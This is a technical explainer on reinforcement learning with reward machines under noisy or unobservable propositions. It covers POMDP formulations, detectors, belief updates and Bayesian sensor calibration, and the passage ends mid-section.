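# Reinforcement learning with reward machines when propositions are noisy or cannot be observed

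## Reward machines, propositions and detectors

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent chooses an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, or episodes, it looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. Some tasks have stages, such as fetching a coffee and then taking it to an office. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks these stages and rewards the agent for completing them. It moves between stages when certain named events occur, so it needs correct information about which events occurred. A simulator can easily supply this information because it holds every fact about its simulated world. A robot with a camera has no such complete record of its surroundings, and researchers have begun to study what it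 can still learn when its information is wrong or missing.

### States, observations and histories

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ, a number of at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent waits for it. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. An agent that sees the state therefore does not need to remember its past. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, relies on this. It stores an estimate q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it shifts that estimate towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

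In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees an observation o instead of the state s, which produces o with probability ω(o | s). *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that presses a button to make a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in, so which way it should go from the hallway depends on what it saw earlier. A good policy may therefore need the whole history of observations and actions. An agent that knows all the probabilities can replace the history with a belief b, which gives a probability to each state. After action a and observation o′, the new belief in s′ is proportional to ω(o′ | s′) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s). The sum is the probability of reaching s′ given the old belief, and ω(o′ | s′) weights it by how likely s′ is to produce the new observation.

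### The machine and its vocabulary

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account of the idea in *Reward Machines*. They argue that because somebody has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its workings from the agent.

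The vocabulary of a reward machine is a finite set P of propositions, yes-or-no facts about a step such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". The propositions that hold at a given step make up that step's label. The machine itself has four parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, among them an initial state u₀;
- a set F of terminal states, where the episode ends;
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when label σ arrives in machine state u;
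- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the number that the agent receives at that moment.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine. Their general version outputs a reward function in each machine state instead of a number. The simulated running robot discussed later needs the general version because it loses a little reward at each step for the force it applies. The coffee-fetching and gold-digging machines, both given in full below, output numbers.

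The machine does not refer to cells, pixels or coordinates. A labelling function L connects it to a particular environment. L takes a transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) and returns its label. Without L, an agent cannot interpret the machine. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, compare this to the position of an employee whose boss asks for the "dax" and wants the "blick" thrown away.

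### The Coffee task with true labels

The usual test bed is a grid called OfficeWorld. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 12 columns and 9 rows. The agent sees its position and moves up, down, left or right; a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The cells that matter for tasks are two coffee machines, an office, a mail point, four locations named A to D, and decorations, which the agent must not step on. In the Coffee task, the agent must visit a coffee machine and then the office.

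The machine for this task has two working states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (coffee fetched), and two terminal states, accepting and rejecting. It moves from u₀ to u₁ on a label that contains coffee but neither office nor decoration. It moves from u₁ to the accepting state, and gives a reward of 1, on a label that contains office but not decoration. A label that contains decoration moves it from either working state to the rejecting state. On any other label that this grid can produce, it stays in the same state and gives a reward of 0.

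Parac and colleagues follow one short episode through the machine:

| Step | Move | Cell | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (4, 6) | {} | u₀ | none |
| 1 | left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4, 6) | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4, 5) | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down | (4, 4) | {office} | accepting | 1 |

The episode's trace is its sequence of labels, ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩. It has five entries because the starting cell gets a label too. The path through the machine, including the initial state, is u₀, u₀, u₁, u₁, u₁, accepting.

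If the agent skips the coffee and walks straight down from (4, 6) to (4, 4), its last move is the same as in the table, down from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4). But the machine is still in u₀, so the reward is 0 instead of 1. No function r(s, a, s′) can return both values for the same transition. The reward depends on history, which an ordinary MDP does not allow.

Adding the machine state to the cell removes the conflict. Moving down from (4, 5) gives a reward of 1 in u₁ and 0 in u₀, whatever else happened earlier. The pair ⟨s, u⟩ behaves like the state of an ordinary MDP, because s changes to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and u then updates by the rule u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a policy over such pairs has the same expected return in this product MDP as in the original task, so every standard algorithm still applies. The product MDP has only 216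 pairs (108 cells times two working machine states), whereas ten moves alone allow more than a million action sequences.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can tell histories apart only by patterns that a regular expression can describe. These patterns include loops, sequences and conditionals, but the machine cannot represent a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a cell.

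### Why the structure speeds learning

Plain Q-learning on pairs of environment and machine states doesn't use the machine's structure. If the agent enters the office before it has coffee, it learns only that the office is a poor place to look for coffee. An agent with access to the machine can use the same transition and its label to compute the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the results counterfactual experiences. Each real step yields one training example per machine state, so the agent can learn how to reach the office with coffee even from a visit without it. With tabular Q-learning, the method still converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

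In tests over 60 runs on four OfficeWorld tasks, agents with counterfactual experiences soon solved all four optimally and far outperformed plain Q-learning. The gap was wider on a Minecraft-like grid, where rewards are rarer. With counterfactual experiences, a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points averaged 9 laps per episode by the end of training, whereas the same deep learning algorithm without them was no better than random after 30 million steps. The method depends on what the agent learns in one stage of a task being useful in another. When the same robot had to pass four markers and collect a single reward at a fifth, counterfactual experiences helped only a little, and not reliably.

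That last task suited a different use of the machine, in which the agent learns a separate small policy for each edge and a higher-level policy that picks among them. The agent tends to learn fast at first this way, but it can end up with a suboptimal solution. For example, a policy rewarded only for reaching coffee heads for the nearest coffee machine even when the other one lies on a shorter route to the office.

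Reward shaping uses the machine to add small intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policies. With γ = 0.9, the Coffee machine gives the agent an extra 0.09 for each step in u₀ and 0.1 for each step in u₁, which slightly encourages it to fetch the coffee. Shaping sped up Q-learning on the grids but did not help in the continuous environments.

### Where the labels come from

All of these methods depend on L. The agent needs it to know which machine state it is in, and every counterfactual experience reuses the same label, so one wrong label carries over to them all. Suppose L wrongly labels an empty corridor as the office. If the agent is in u₀, the machine stays there, but the counterfactual experience for u₁ records a reward of 1 for walking down that corridor.

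Even a correct L takes work to write, because the user needs one for each environment, general enough to serve many tasks and specific enough for the task at hand, as Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*. According to Li and colleagues, almost all deep reinforcement learning methods that use formal task languages rely on a handmade labelling function built on the simulator. Krug and Neider drop labels and instead put arithmetical conditions on the raw state, such as bounds on the agent's coordinates, on the machine's edges. Their agents did as well as agents with ordinary reward machines. But such conditions need a state to test, so they are of little use when the agent's camera image does not show clearly whether the light was red.

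Outside simulation, labels are normally imperfect. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumption of perfect labels unrealistic because robot sensors, which serve as the labelling function L in practice, are seldom perfect. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car at a junction. The car has to judge the propositions in its task, such as whether a pedestrian is crossing, what colour the light is and what the other drivers intend, from noisy or obstructed cameras and laser scanners.

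A detector replaces L in such a case. It can be a sensor, a trained classifier or a vision-language model, and Li and colleagues call it an abstraction model. It uses the agent's observations so far to estimate either the propositions or the machine state itself. It may miss events, report events that never happened, or return a probability where the machine requires a yes or no. In Li and colleagues' framework, L still determines the true rewards, which the agent receives during training, but the agent cannot use L to choose actions.

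Uncertain labels differ from random transitions, where the label is certain but the next machine state is random. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024), for example, a warehouse robot arrives at the pickup point and finds, one time in five, that the item is not ready. Uncertain labels also differ from random rewards, where the label and transition are certain but the reward varies. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of mining ore whose market price varies.

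### Gold Mining

Li and colleagues study uncertain labels with a toy problem small enough to work through by hand. A robot on a four-by-four grid has to dig up at least one piece of gold and bring it to a depot in the bottom-left corner. It can move in the four directions or dig, and it always knows which cell it is in. The two propositions are gold, which holds when the robot digs in a cell that yields gold, and depot, which holds when the robot is in the corner cell.

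The reward machine again has two working states. Digging up gold moves it from u₀ to u₁ and gives no reward. Arriving at the depot ends the episode, with a reward of 1 if the machine is in u₁ and 0 if it is in u₀.

All four cells of the rightmost column yield gold. Two cells of the second column yield iron pyrite, or fool's gold, which is worthless, and the robot cannot reliably tell the two metals apart. What it has is a detector that assigns each cell a probability of gold. On a poster for the paper, Li and colleagues print the values for the whole grid:

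| Cells | What digging yields | Robot's estimated probability of gold |
|---|---|---|
| Rightmost column, all four cells | gold | 0.8 each |
| Second column, one of the two middle cells | iron pyrite | 0.6 |
| Second column, the other middle cell | iron pyrite | 0.3 |
| The remaining ten cells | nothing | 0 |

The estimate depends only on the cell, so digging repeatedly in one place always returns the same number. Whether the cell holds gold does not change either. The cell with an estimate of 0.6 is a problem because the detector rates gold there as more likely than not, but there is none. It is also closer to the depot than the real gold is. Continuing from that cell to the rightmost column and back takes four extra moves. With a penalty of 0.02 per move and a discount factor of 0.99, these moves add 0.08 in penalties and take about 4% off the final reward. This loss is small compared with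 the reward of 1, which the robot never receives for pyrite.

A robot with access to L could simply dig in the rightmost column until the machine moves from u₀ to u₁, then head for the depot. Without L, the robot cannot tell from what it sees when it digs whether the machine has moved, so it has to decide when to leave for the depot without knowing which state the machine is in.

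## The task as a partially observable decision problem

The robot in Gold Mining never sees the machine state, so its task is a POMDP, although the grid by itself is an ordinary MDP. Li and colleagues extend this idea to environments whose own state may also be partly hidden. They then prove when an agent is worse off without the true labelling function and when it is not.

### The Noisy Reward Machine Environment

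Their definition has four components, ⟨E, R, L, M⟩:

- E is the environment, a POMDP without a reward function, in which μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s.
- R is the reward machine, which the agent knows.
- L is the true labelling function, which is hidden from the agent.
- M is the detector. It maps the history so far, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), to an output zₜ.

The agent looks for a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, z₁, …, zₜ) that maximises the expected discounted sum of the true rewards.

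The agent receives these rewards only in training, and the policy does not take them as input, so it can later run where rewards are unavailable. This limits the policy, because a reward can reveal something about the hidden state. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the history in a POMDP should include past rewards for this reason. The limit makes no difference in Gold Mining, because the machine gives a reward only at the depot, when the episode is over.

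### The equivalent POMDP

To turn this into a standard POMDP, Li and colleagues take the pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state as the hidden state. The actions and observations stay the same. The rest follows from the machine and the environment:

- Transitions: p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) = u′, and 0 otherwise.
- Rewards: r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).
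- Observations: ω′(o | ⟨s, u⟩) = ω(o | s).
- Start: μ′(⟨s, u⟩) = μ(s) if u = u₀, and 0 otherwise.

The transitions and rewards are the same as in the product MDP for the Coffee task, but the observation depends only on s, so the agent never sees u directly. In Gold Mining, 16 cells and two working machine states make 32 pairs. Digging in the rightmost column changes ⟨cell, u₀⟩ to ⟨cell, u₁⟩ with probability 1, and the robot observes the same cell before and after.

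Li and colleagues prove that this POMDP is equivalent to the Noisy Reward Machine Environment (their Theorem 4.1), meaning that every policy for one problem has a counterpart for the other that acts identically after every history and has the same expected return. A policy in the noisy environment uses the history and the detector's outputs, but each output is a function of the history, so a policy that receives only the history can compute the outputs. Any learning algorithm for POMDPs can therefore solve the task in principle, for example one that trains a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the past. Such an algorithm does not use what the agent knows about the machine.

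### What the detector and the labels are worth

The equivalent POMDP does not include the detector M, so replacing M with another detector leaves optimal behaviour unchanged (Theorem 4.2). If the mining robot's estimates were 0.5 in every cell, its best policy would still be to walk to the rightmost column, dig once and carry the gold to the depot. The theorem does not cover how long an agent needs to find the best policy, and a good detector can greatly reduce the training required.

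The theorem also depends on M having no input except the history. A second camera that shows something new changes the observations O and their probabilities ω, so it is not a detector in this sense, and it can raise the best achievable return.

By Theorem 4.3, if the environment is an MDP, the agent's optimal behaviour is the same whether or not it sees the true label after every action. The label depends on s, a and s′, which are all in the history, so an optimal policy can use the labels even if the agent doesn't receive them. The agent still has to find that policy. In Gold Mining it can do so from the true rewards, because trips through the rightmost column earn 1 at the depot and trips through the pyrite earn 0.

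If the environment is a POMDP, the missing labels can cost a lot. Li and colleagues show this with a world that has two states, s₀ and s₁. Each is equally likely at the start, and the state then never changes. The agent always receives the same observation, which gives it no information. It earns 1 for action a₀ in s₀ or a₁ in s₁, and 0 otherwise. Their version has one proposition, A, which holds in s₀. But a reward machine cannot pay according to the action unless the label shows the action, so the example needs another proposition, B, which holds when the agent takes a₀:

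| State | Action | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a₀ | {A, B} | 1 |
| s₀ | a₁ | {A} | 0 |
| s₁ | a₀ | {B} | 0 |
| s₁ | a₁ | {} | 1 |

An agent without labels has to guess, so it earns 0.5 per step on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent with labels also has to guess its first action, because the label arrives afterwards. From then on it knows the state and earns 1 per step, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.5 on average.

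A reward of 1 for a₀ is possible only in s₀, so the reward would identify the state as well as the label does. The gap between 5 and 9.5 exists because the policy has to run without seeing its rewards. An agent that kept receiving true rewards after training would lose nothing in this example.

### Unknown labelling function or hidden state

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, treats these two situations as separate problems. Its fully observed example is Gold Mining, and its partially observed one is Traffic Light, in which a car has to drive through an intersection, pick up a package and drive home. The light stays green for a random time, turns yellow for one step and then stays red for a random time. The car's only camera faces forwards, so the car cannot see the light's colour if it reverses into the intersection.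 Picking up the package earns 1. Coming home with it earns another 1, or −1 if the car has ever crossed on red. Because the penalty comes only at the end, the car's reward does not change at the moment it runs a red light.

The mining robot sees the whole state but does not know the function L that maps states to labels. A perfect detector is possible there, and more data can bring the robot closer to one. In Traffic Light, even an engineer who knew L could not use it to label a crossing made in reverse, because L depends on the colour of the light, which the observation does not contain. The best possible detector can only return a probability. In the 2024 experiments, Li and colleagues kept training their detectors on fresh data in Traffic Light to check that the difficulty remains even with practically unlimited data.

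A belief over machine states also means something different in the two situations. In the equivalent POMDP, L is part of the transition function, so for Gold Mining the exact probability of u₁ given the history is always 0 or 1. The robot's estimate of 0.6 for a pyrite cell expresses its uncertainty about which of several POMDPs it is in, rather than a probability within that POMDP.

The hidden state can include the unknown map of gold cells to account for this uncertainty. Six cells have an estimate above 0, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible maps. Suppose the robot's estimates are the prior probabilities and the cells are independent. After one dig in the cell rated 0.6, the belief in u₁ is 0.6. Digging there again does not change the belief, because the map stays the same. If the robot instead digs in two different cells rated 0.8, the belief is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

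### The exact belief

If the agent knew all the probabilities, it could compute the exact belief with the standard POMDP update, applied to pairs. Let b(s, u) be the current probability of the pair ⟨s, u⟩. At the first observation o, b(s, u₀) is proportional to μ(s) ω(o | s), and every other machine state has probability 0. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

b′(s′, u′) ∝ ω(o′ | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s, u),

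where the sum runs over all pairs ⟨s, u⟩ for which δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) = u′. Unlike the update for environment states alone, the sum counts only those ways of arriving at s′ that also put the machine in u′. Adding up b′(s′, u′) over all s′ gives the belief over machine states. Li and colleagues write the same quantity as an average over all the state trajectories that could lie behind the history, since each trajectory leads to exactly one machine state.

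A simplified Traffic Light shows why the update has to work on pairs. In the long run the light is red 36% of the time, according to Li and colleagues in 2022. Suppose that a red light is still red one step later with probability 0.9. For the 36% to stay constant, a light that is not red must then turn red with probability 0.05625. The car reverses through the intersection without having seen the light for a long time, so its belief that it crossed on red is 0.36. One step later, it sees the light:

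- If the light is red, the two explanations have weights 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.324 (it was red during the crossing) and 0.64 × 0.05625 = 0.036 (it has just turned red). The belief rises to 0.324 / 0.36 = 0.9.
- If the light is not red, the same calculation lowers the belief to about 0.06.

So a later observation changes the belief about the event. An agent that stored only the machine-state probabilities, 0.36 and 0.64, could not make this correction, because it would have no record that "crossed on red" goes together with "the light was red a moment ago".

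The update requires p, ω, μ and L, and people usually turn to reinforcement learning because they do not have them. Each update also takes on the order of |S|² × |U| multiplications, where |S| and |U| are the numbers of environment and machine states. That is about 23,000 for the Coffee grid, but an environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so one update could take more than a trillion multiplications for each machine state. In continuous environments, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution.

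Tracking the propositions instead of the environment state does not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues observe that it may require the joint distribution of all propositions at all steps so far. Their Kitchen task has four propositions, one for each of three chores and one for leaving, which makes 2⁴⁰ or about a trillion combinations after ten steps. Even in these small worlds, they had to approximate a reference belief by hand for their 2022 experiments. For Traffic Light they assigned a probability of 0.36 to every crossing where the colour was uncertain. For Kitchen they assumed the robot knows the state of every chore as soon as it enters the room.

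Practical methods therefore approximate the belief over machine states, either by updating it step by step from the detector's outputs or by training a network to predict it. In the 2024 framework, the policy receives the history alongside this belief, because the belief leaves out everything else the agent has learned about its surroundings.

### What the agent knows in each formulation

The 2022 version defines the problem without a detector. The agent knows the machine but not the labelling function L, and the methods differ in how they replace L. The 2024 version adds the detector to the definition and states that true rewards are available only in training. Its experiments gave the agents more help than this definition does. Outside Gold Mining, Li and colleagues trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes per task that included the true labels and machine states. They list training without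 true rewards as future work.

Parac and colleagues start from a different position. In their noisy labelled MDP the agent sees the full environment state and does not know the machine, which it has to learn. In place of a label it receives a probability for each proposition at each step. They make three assumptions:

- Each proposition's probability depends only on the output of its own sensor.
- The agent always knows whether the episode has ended and whether it has reached the goal.
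- The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a dead end and 0 otherwise.

The agent can infer some of what it cannot observe from the true termination signal. In the Coffee task, if the agent steps into the office and the episode continues, it cannot have had any coffee. Parac and colleagues consider the signal reasonable when a supervisor, such as a human, can judge whether the task is complete. Under the assumption about sensors, the probability of coffee depends only on the latest sensor output, which discards information from earlier visits. A coffee machine stays in its cell, so an agent that combined the outputs from many visits could become almost certain of what the cell contains. A policy that also takes the agent's position as input may still learn where the coffee is.

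Newer work differs on the independence of propositions. In *RM-VLM* (2026), the agent receives predicted labels with known true and false positive rates for each proposition, and a state-dependent prior encodes which propositions can occur together. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) provides the least information, leaving both the machine and the labelling function unknown.

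The oldest of these formulations uses reward machines as a memory for partially observable environments. It looks similar to the others, but there the agent has no doubt about the labels:

| Formulation | Environment state | Information about labels | True feedback | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues, machines as memory | partly hidden | true labels, computed from observations | rewards | learned |
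| Li and colleagues, 2022 | visible or partly hidden | estimates from a model that replaces L | rewards for learning | given |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | visible or partly hidden | any detector that uses the history | rewards, in training only | given |
| Parac and colleagues, 2026 | visible | a probability for each proposition | end of episode and success | learned |

### Reward machines as memory

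In the formulation of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the labelling function takes an observation, an action and the next observation. The agent has all three, so it can always compute the machine state. It cannot observe the environment's state, and the machine serves to record what matters about that state.

In the cookie example, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in the green or the blue room. Four machine states are enough: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. After the agent presses the button, the state "a cookie in one of the two rooms" represents its uncertainty as a belief of one half in each room. If the agent then finds the green room empty, the machine moves to "a cookie in the blue room".

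Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. They prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, since the machine can have one state for each belief. A policy that is optimal given the observation and the state of a perfect machine is also optimal for the POMDP.

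A reward machine can predict every reward correctly yet be useless as memory, as when it gives a reward of 1 for eating a cookie and stores no history. In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) describe a task in which an agent must fetch a key, use it to reach a toilet in a locked room, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest correct reward machine has two states, toilet visited or not, and does not record whether the agent has the key. Wu and colleagues add a separate transition machine that predicts the next observation, so it must track the key. Their method applies to environments without randomness, where it constructed the machines up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods.

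Counterfactual experiences make reward machines efficient, but partial observability also makes them less useful. For example, an agent cannot find a cookie in the green room when the machine state is "a cookie in the blue room". If the agent reuses an experience of finding one there for that state, its estimates become biased.

Traffic Light does not fit this formulation because no function of the car's observations determines whether the light was red when the car crossed in reverse.

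### Temporal-logic objectives when the model is known

Researchers in formal verification study a related problem in which the planner has a complete model, including p, ω and L. Instead of a reward machine, they often use a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which can describe behaviour that never ends, such as visiting a charging point infinitely often while always avoiding a certain room. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, translate the formula into an automaton and form hidden pairs of environment state and automaton state, much as Li and colleagues do with the reward machine. The agent then has a Büchi objective, meaning it succeeds if it passes through accepting pairs infinitely often.

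This problem is undecidable in general, even with a complete model. For Büchi objectives, no algorithm can always compute the highest probability of success, or even tell whether any policy has a chance of success above zero. An algorithm can, however, decide whether some policy succeeds with probability 1, because the answer depends only on the belief's support (the set of states with probability above zero), and a finite model has finitely many supports.

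Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revelations* that for some very simple ω-regular objectives, it is undecidable whether success with probability 1 is possible. The ω-regular objectives include all LTL formulas. Zhou and colleagues call success with probability 1 the only property that one can certify, which is therefore too generous for temporal objectives in general.

A reward machine with a discount factor below 1 is easier in this respect. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 that arrives after 1,000 steps is worth less than 0.00005 at the start. A planner with a finite model can therefore get arbitrarily close to the optimum while ignoring everything beyond a sufficiently distant horizon, although this may take an enormous amount of computation.

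Belly and colleagues also identify two classes of POMDP, weakly and strongly revealing, for which they give exact algorithms. In both classes, the agent eventually learns the full current state with probability 1. This condition is demanding for a task with a reward machine, because the current state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩. A car that sees the light from the front learns the light's present colour but not whether it was red during an earlier crossing. *REBA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to continuous environments, where the agent never learns the state perfectly. Its planner counts a belief as a revelation when the belief is concentrated enough and the latest observation has changed it enough. In patrol and navigation tests, the planner matched or beat every comparison method.

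For cases outside the decidable classes, Zhou and colleagues compute only a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success. They look for winning supports, which are sets of states from which a single policy succeeds with probability 1 whichever state is the real one. The reward for a belief is the largest probability it assigns to any one winning support. They do not add the probabilities of several winning supports, because the agent can follow only one policy and each support may require a different one. A planner uses random simulations to search for actions that lead to beliefs with a high reward.

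In a small test world, the agent had to avoid two states forever and keep returning to either of two others. The planner steered it to a belief that assigned probability 0.8 to a winning support, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.8. An earlier method, which sets rewards as if the agent could see the state, reported a success probability of 1 for the same task, but its policy never succeeded.

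The method handled models with more than 40,000 pairs, and computing the rewards for the largest took about 190 seconds. The search for a policy was less reliable. On a 50-by-50 grid, the planner achieved a probability of 0.53 for avoiding traps and visiting a goal infinitely often, but only 0.33 for avoiding traps and visiting it at least once. Any policy that does the first also does the second, so the lower figure must come from an incomplete search. On a 120-by-120 grid, the probabilities fell to 0.06 and 0. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the method to agents that learn without a model.

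## How detectors err and how their outputs become probabilities

The usefulness of a detector's outputs depends on the kinds of errors it makes and on how common the event is.

### Errors that matter to a reward machine

A detector gives a false positive when it reports a proposition that does not hold, and a false negative when it fails to report one that does. The effect of an error depends on the machine state. In the Coffee task, a false report of coffee advances the agent's estimate of the machine state from u₀ to u₁, but it changes nothing if the estimate is already u₁. If the detector misses the coffee, the agent can go back for another reading. A false report of a decoration is worse because it puts the estimate in the rejecting state, and no later label leads out of that state.

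Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, give an example with an office of ten cells in two rows. The agent must bring coffee to the office without entering an obstacle. Its estimated map contains four false positives and one false negative. On the correct route, the agent collects these labels:

| Cell on the route | True label | Estimated label |
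|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st | {} | {} |
| Top row, 2nd | {coffee} | {coffee, obstacle} |
| Top row, 3rd | {} | {} |
| Top row, 4th | {} | {office} |
| Bottom row, 4th | {office} | {office} |

With the estimated labels, the machine fails in the second cell, yet the agent earns a reward of 1 in the last. No other reward machine could reproduce the true rewards from these labels either, because the agent can collect the same five estimated labels and earn no reward. This happens if it walks into the outer wall at the fourth cell instead of stepping down, and stays there, as it would in OfficeWorld.

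Some errors occur independently at each reading, for example because of random sensor noise. If a decoration sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of readings, independently each time, then a walk that avoids all decorations has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm over five readings and about a 63% chance over 100. Taking another reading in the same place helps against such errors, because two false alarms in a row are rare.

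Other errors repeat whenever the same situation recurs, as with the pyrite cell rated 0.6 in Gold Mining. An agent that treats repeated errors as independent grows more confident with each reading, even though it has gained no new evidence.

Sensor readings may also carry no information about a proposition. In the Kitchen task of Li and colleagues, each chore is already done with probability 1/3 when the episode starts, and the robot cannot see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen. Until then, the best estimate a detector can return is 1/3 for each chore.

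### From a detection to a probability

Parac and colleagues give each proposition its own binary sensor, which either fires or stays silent. Two numbers describe the sensor:

- Its sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the proposition holds.
- Its specificity is the probability that it stays silent when the proposition does not hold.

The agent needs the reverse, the probability that the proposition holds given what the sensor did. For this it also needs the base rate, which is the probability that the proposition holds before any reading. The sensor fires correctly with probability sensitivity × base rate, and falsely with probability (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). Bayes' rule divides the correct part by the total:

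P(holds | fires) = sensitivity × base rate / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In the same way, for a silent sensor:

P(holds | silent) = (1 − sensitivity) × base rate / [(1 − sensitivity) × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)]

In the example that Parac and colleagues work through, the coffee sensor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99, and 2 of the 108 cells contain coffee. Imagine 100 readings in every cell:

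| | Coffee in the cell | No coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fires | 198 | 106 | 304 |
| Sensor stays silent | 2 | 10,494 | 10,496 |
| Total | 200 | 10,600 | 10,800 |

When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is 198/304, or about 65%. When it does not fire, the probability is 2/10,496, or about 0.02%. The sensor is wrong on 1% of readings in cells with coffee and in cells without it, but there are 53 times as many cells without coffee, so false alarms make up about a third of all detections. The grid has only one office, so an equally accurate office sensor is wrong more often than right when it fires, with 107 false alarms for every 99 correct detections.

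For rare events, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. A coffee sensor with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99 would still be right only 65% of the time when it fired. Raising its specificity to 0.999 instead of perfecting its sensitivity would make it right 95% of the time.

For this reason, Parać and colleagues in 2024 described the noise in their experiments by the probability that a detection is correct, since the sensor's accuracy is not very informative. The 2026 study calls this probability "sensor confidence", but the 2024 paper uses that term for the sensor's accuracy. With coffee in 2 of 108 cells, a confidence of 80% in the 2026 sense requires a sensor that is 99.5% accurate both when coffee is present and when it is absent. If the sensor were only 80% accurate in each case, just 7% of its detections would be correct.

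Verginis and colleagues use a more general sensor model. Their agent receives readings about distant cells as well as its own, and the error rates can depend on the agent's position and the cell being read. The same rule applies to each reading, and the resulting probability becomes the base rate for the next reading of that cell.

### When the policy changes the base rate

Parac and colleagues set the base rate to the relative occurrence of each proposition in the environment. A base rate of 2/108 is right for an agent that is equally likely to be in any cell, but a trained agent heads straight for the coffee. In the short Coffee episode described earlier, the agent takes one of its five readings at a coffee machine. If it always walks like this, the base rate is 0.2 and 96% of detections are correct, well above the 65% calculated from 2/108.

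For events that the agent learns to avoid, the error goes the other way. Suppose decorations occupy 6 of the 108 cells and their sensor is also 99% accurate both ways. With a base rate of 6/108, a detection is correct with probability 85%. If a trained agent steps on a decoration only once in 10,000 steps, the true probability falls to 1%, but the agent still assumes 85%.

If the sensor's error rates have stayed the same, the correction is simple. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by one minus that probability. The agent multiplies the odds after a detection by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. For coffee this gives 1.87 × 0.25 / 0.0189 ≈ 24.8, which is the 96% again. The agent can even estimate the new base rate without true labels, from how often the sensor fires:

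base rate = (share of readings on which it fires − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A sensor that fires on 20.6% of readings gives (0.206 − 0.01) / 0.98 = 0.2.

A new policy can also change the error rates themselves. In Colour Matching, another task from Li and colleagues, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. The estimates are least certain when the car stays near the distance that counts as touching. A trained agent can avoid this uncertainty by driving closer to the pillar. The change in policy helps here, but a policy could equally lead an agent into places where its detector is poor.

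Li and colleagues first trained their detectors on data from a random policy. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they then trained them further on data from the policy as it learned, which removes the distribution shift but requires true labels throughout. Parac and colleagues keep their sensor model fixed, although they note that a policy that exploits a reward machine concentrates on near-optimal paths. A fixed bias may do limited harm to a policy that takes the belief as an input, because the policy can learn what usually follows a reported probability of 65%. The bias does more harm where the agent treats that probability as accurate, for instance when deciding that an episode is over.

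### The probability of a whole label

The machine reads labels, so the agent has to combine the probabilities of single propositions. If pₗ is the probability of proposition l at this step, Parac and colleagues compute the probability of a label σ as a product:

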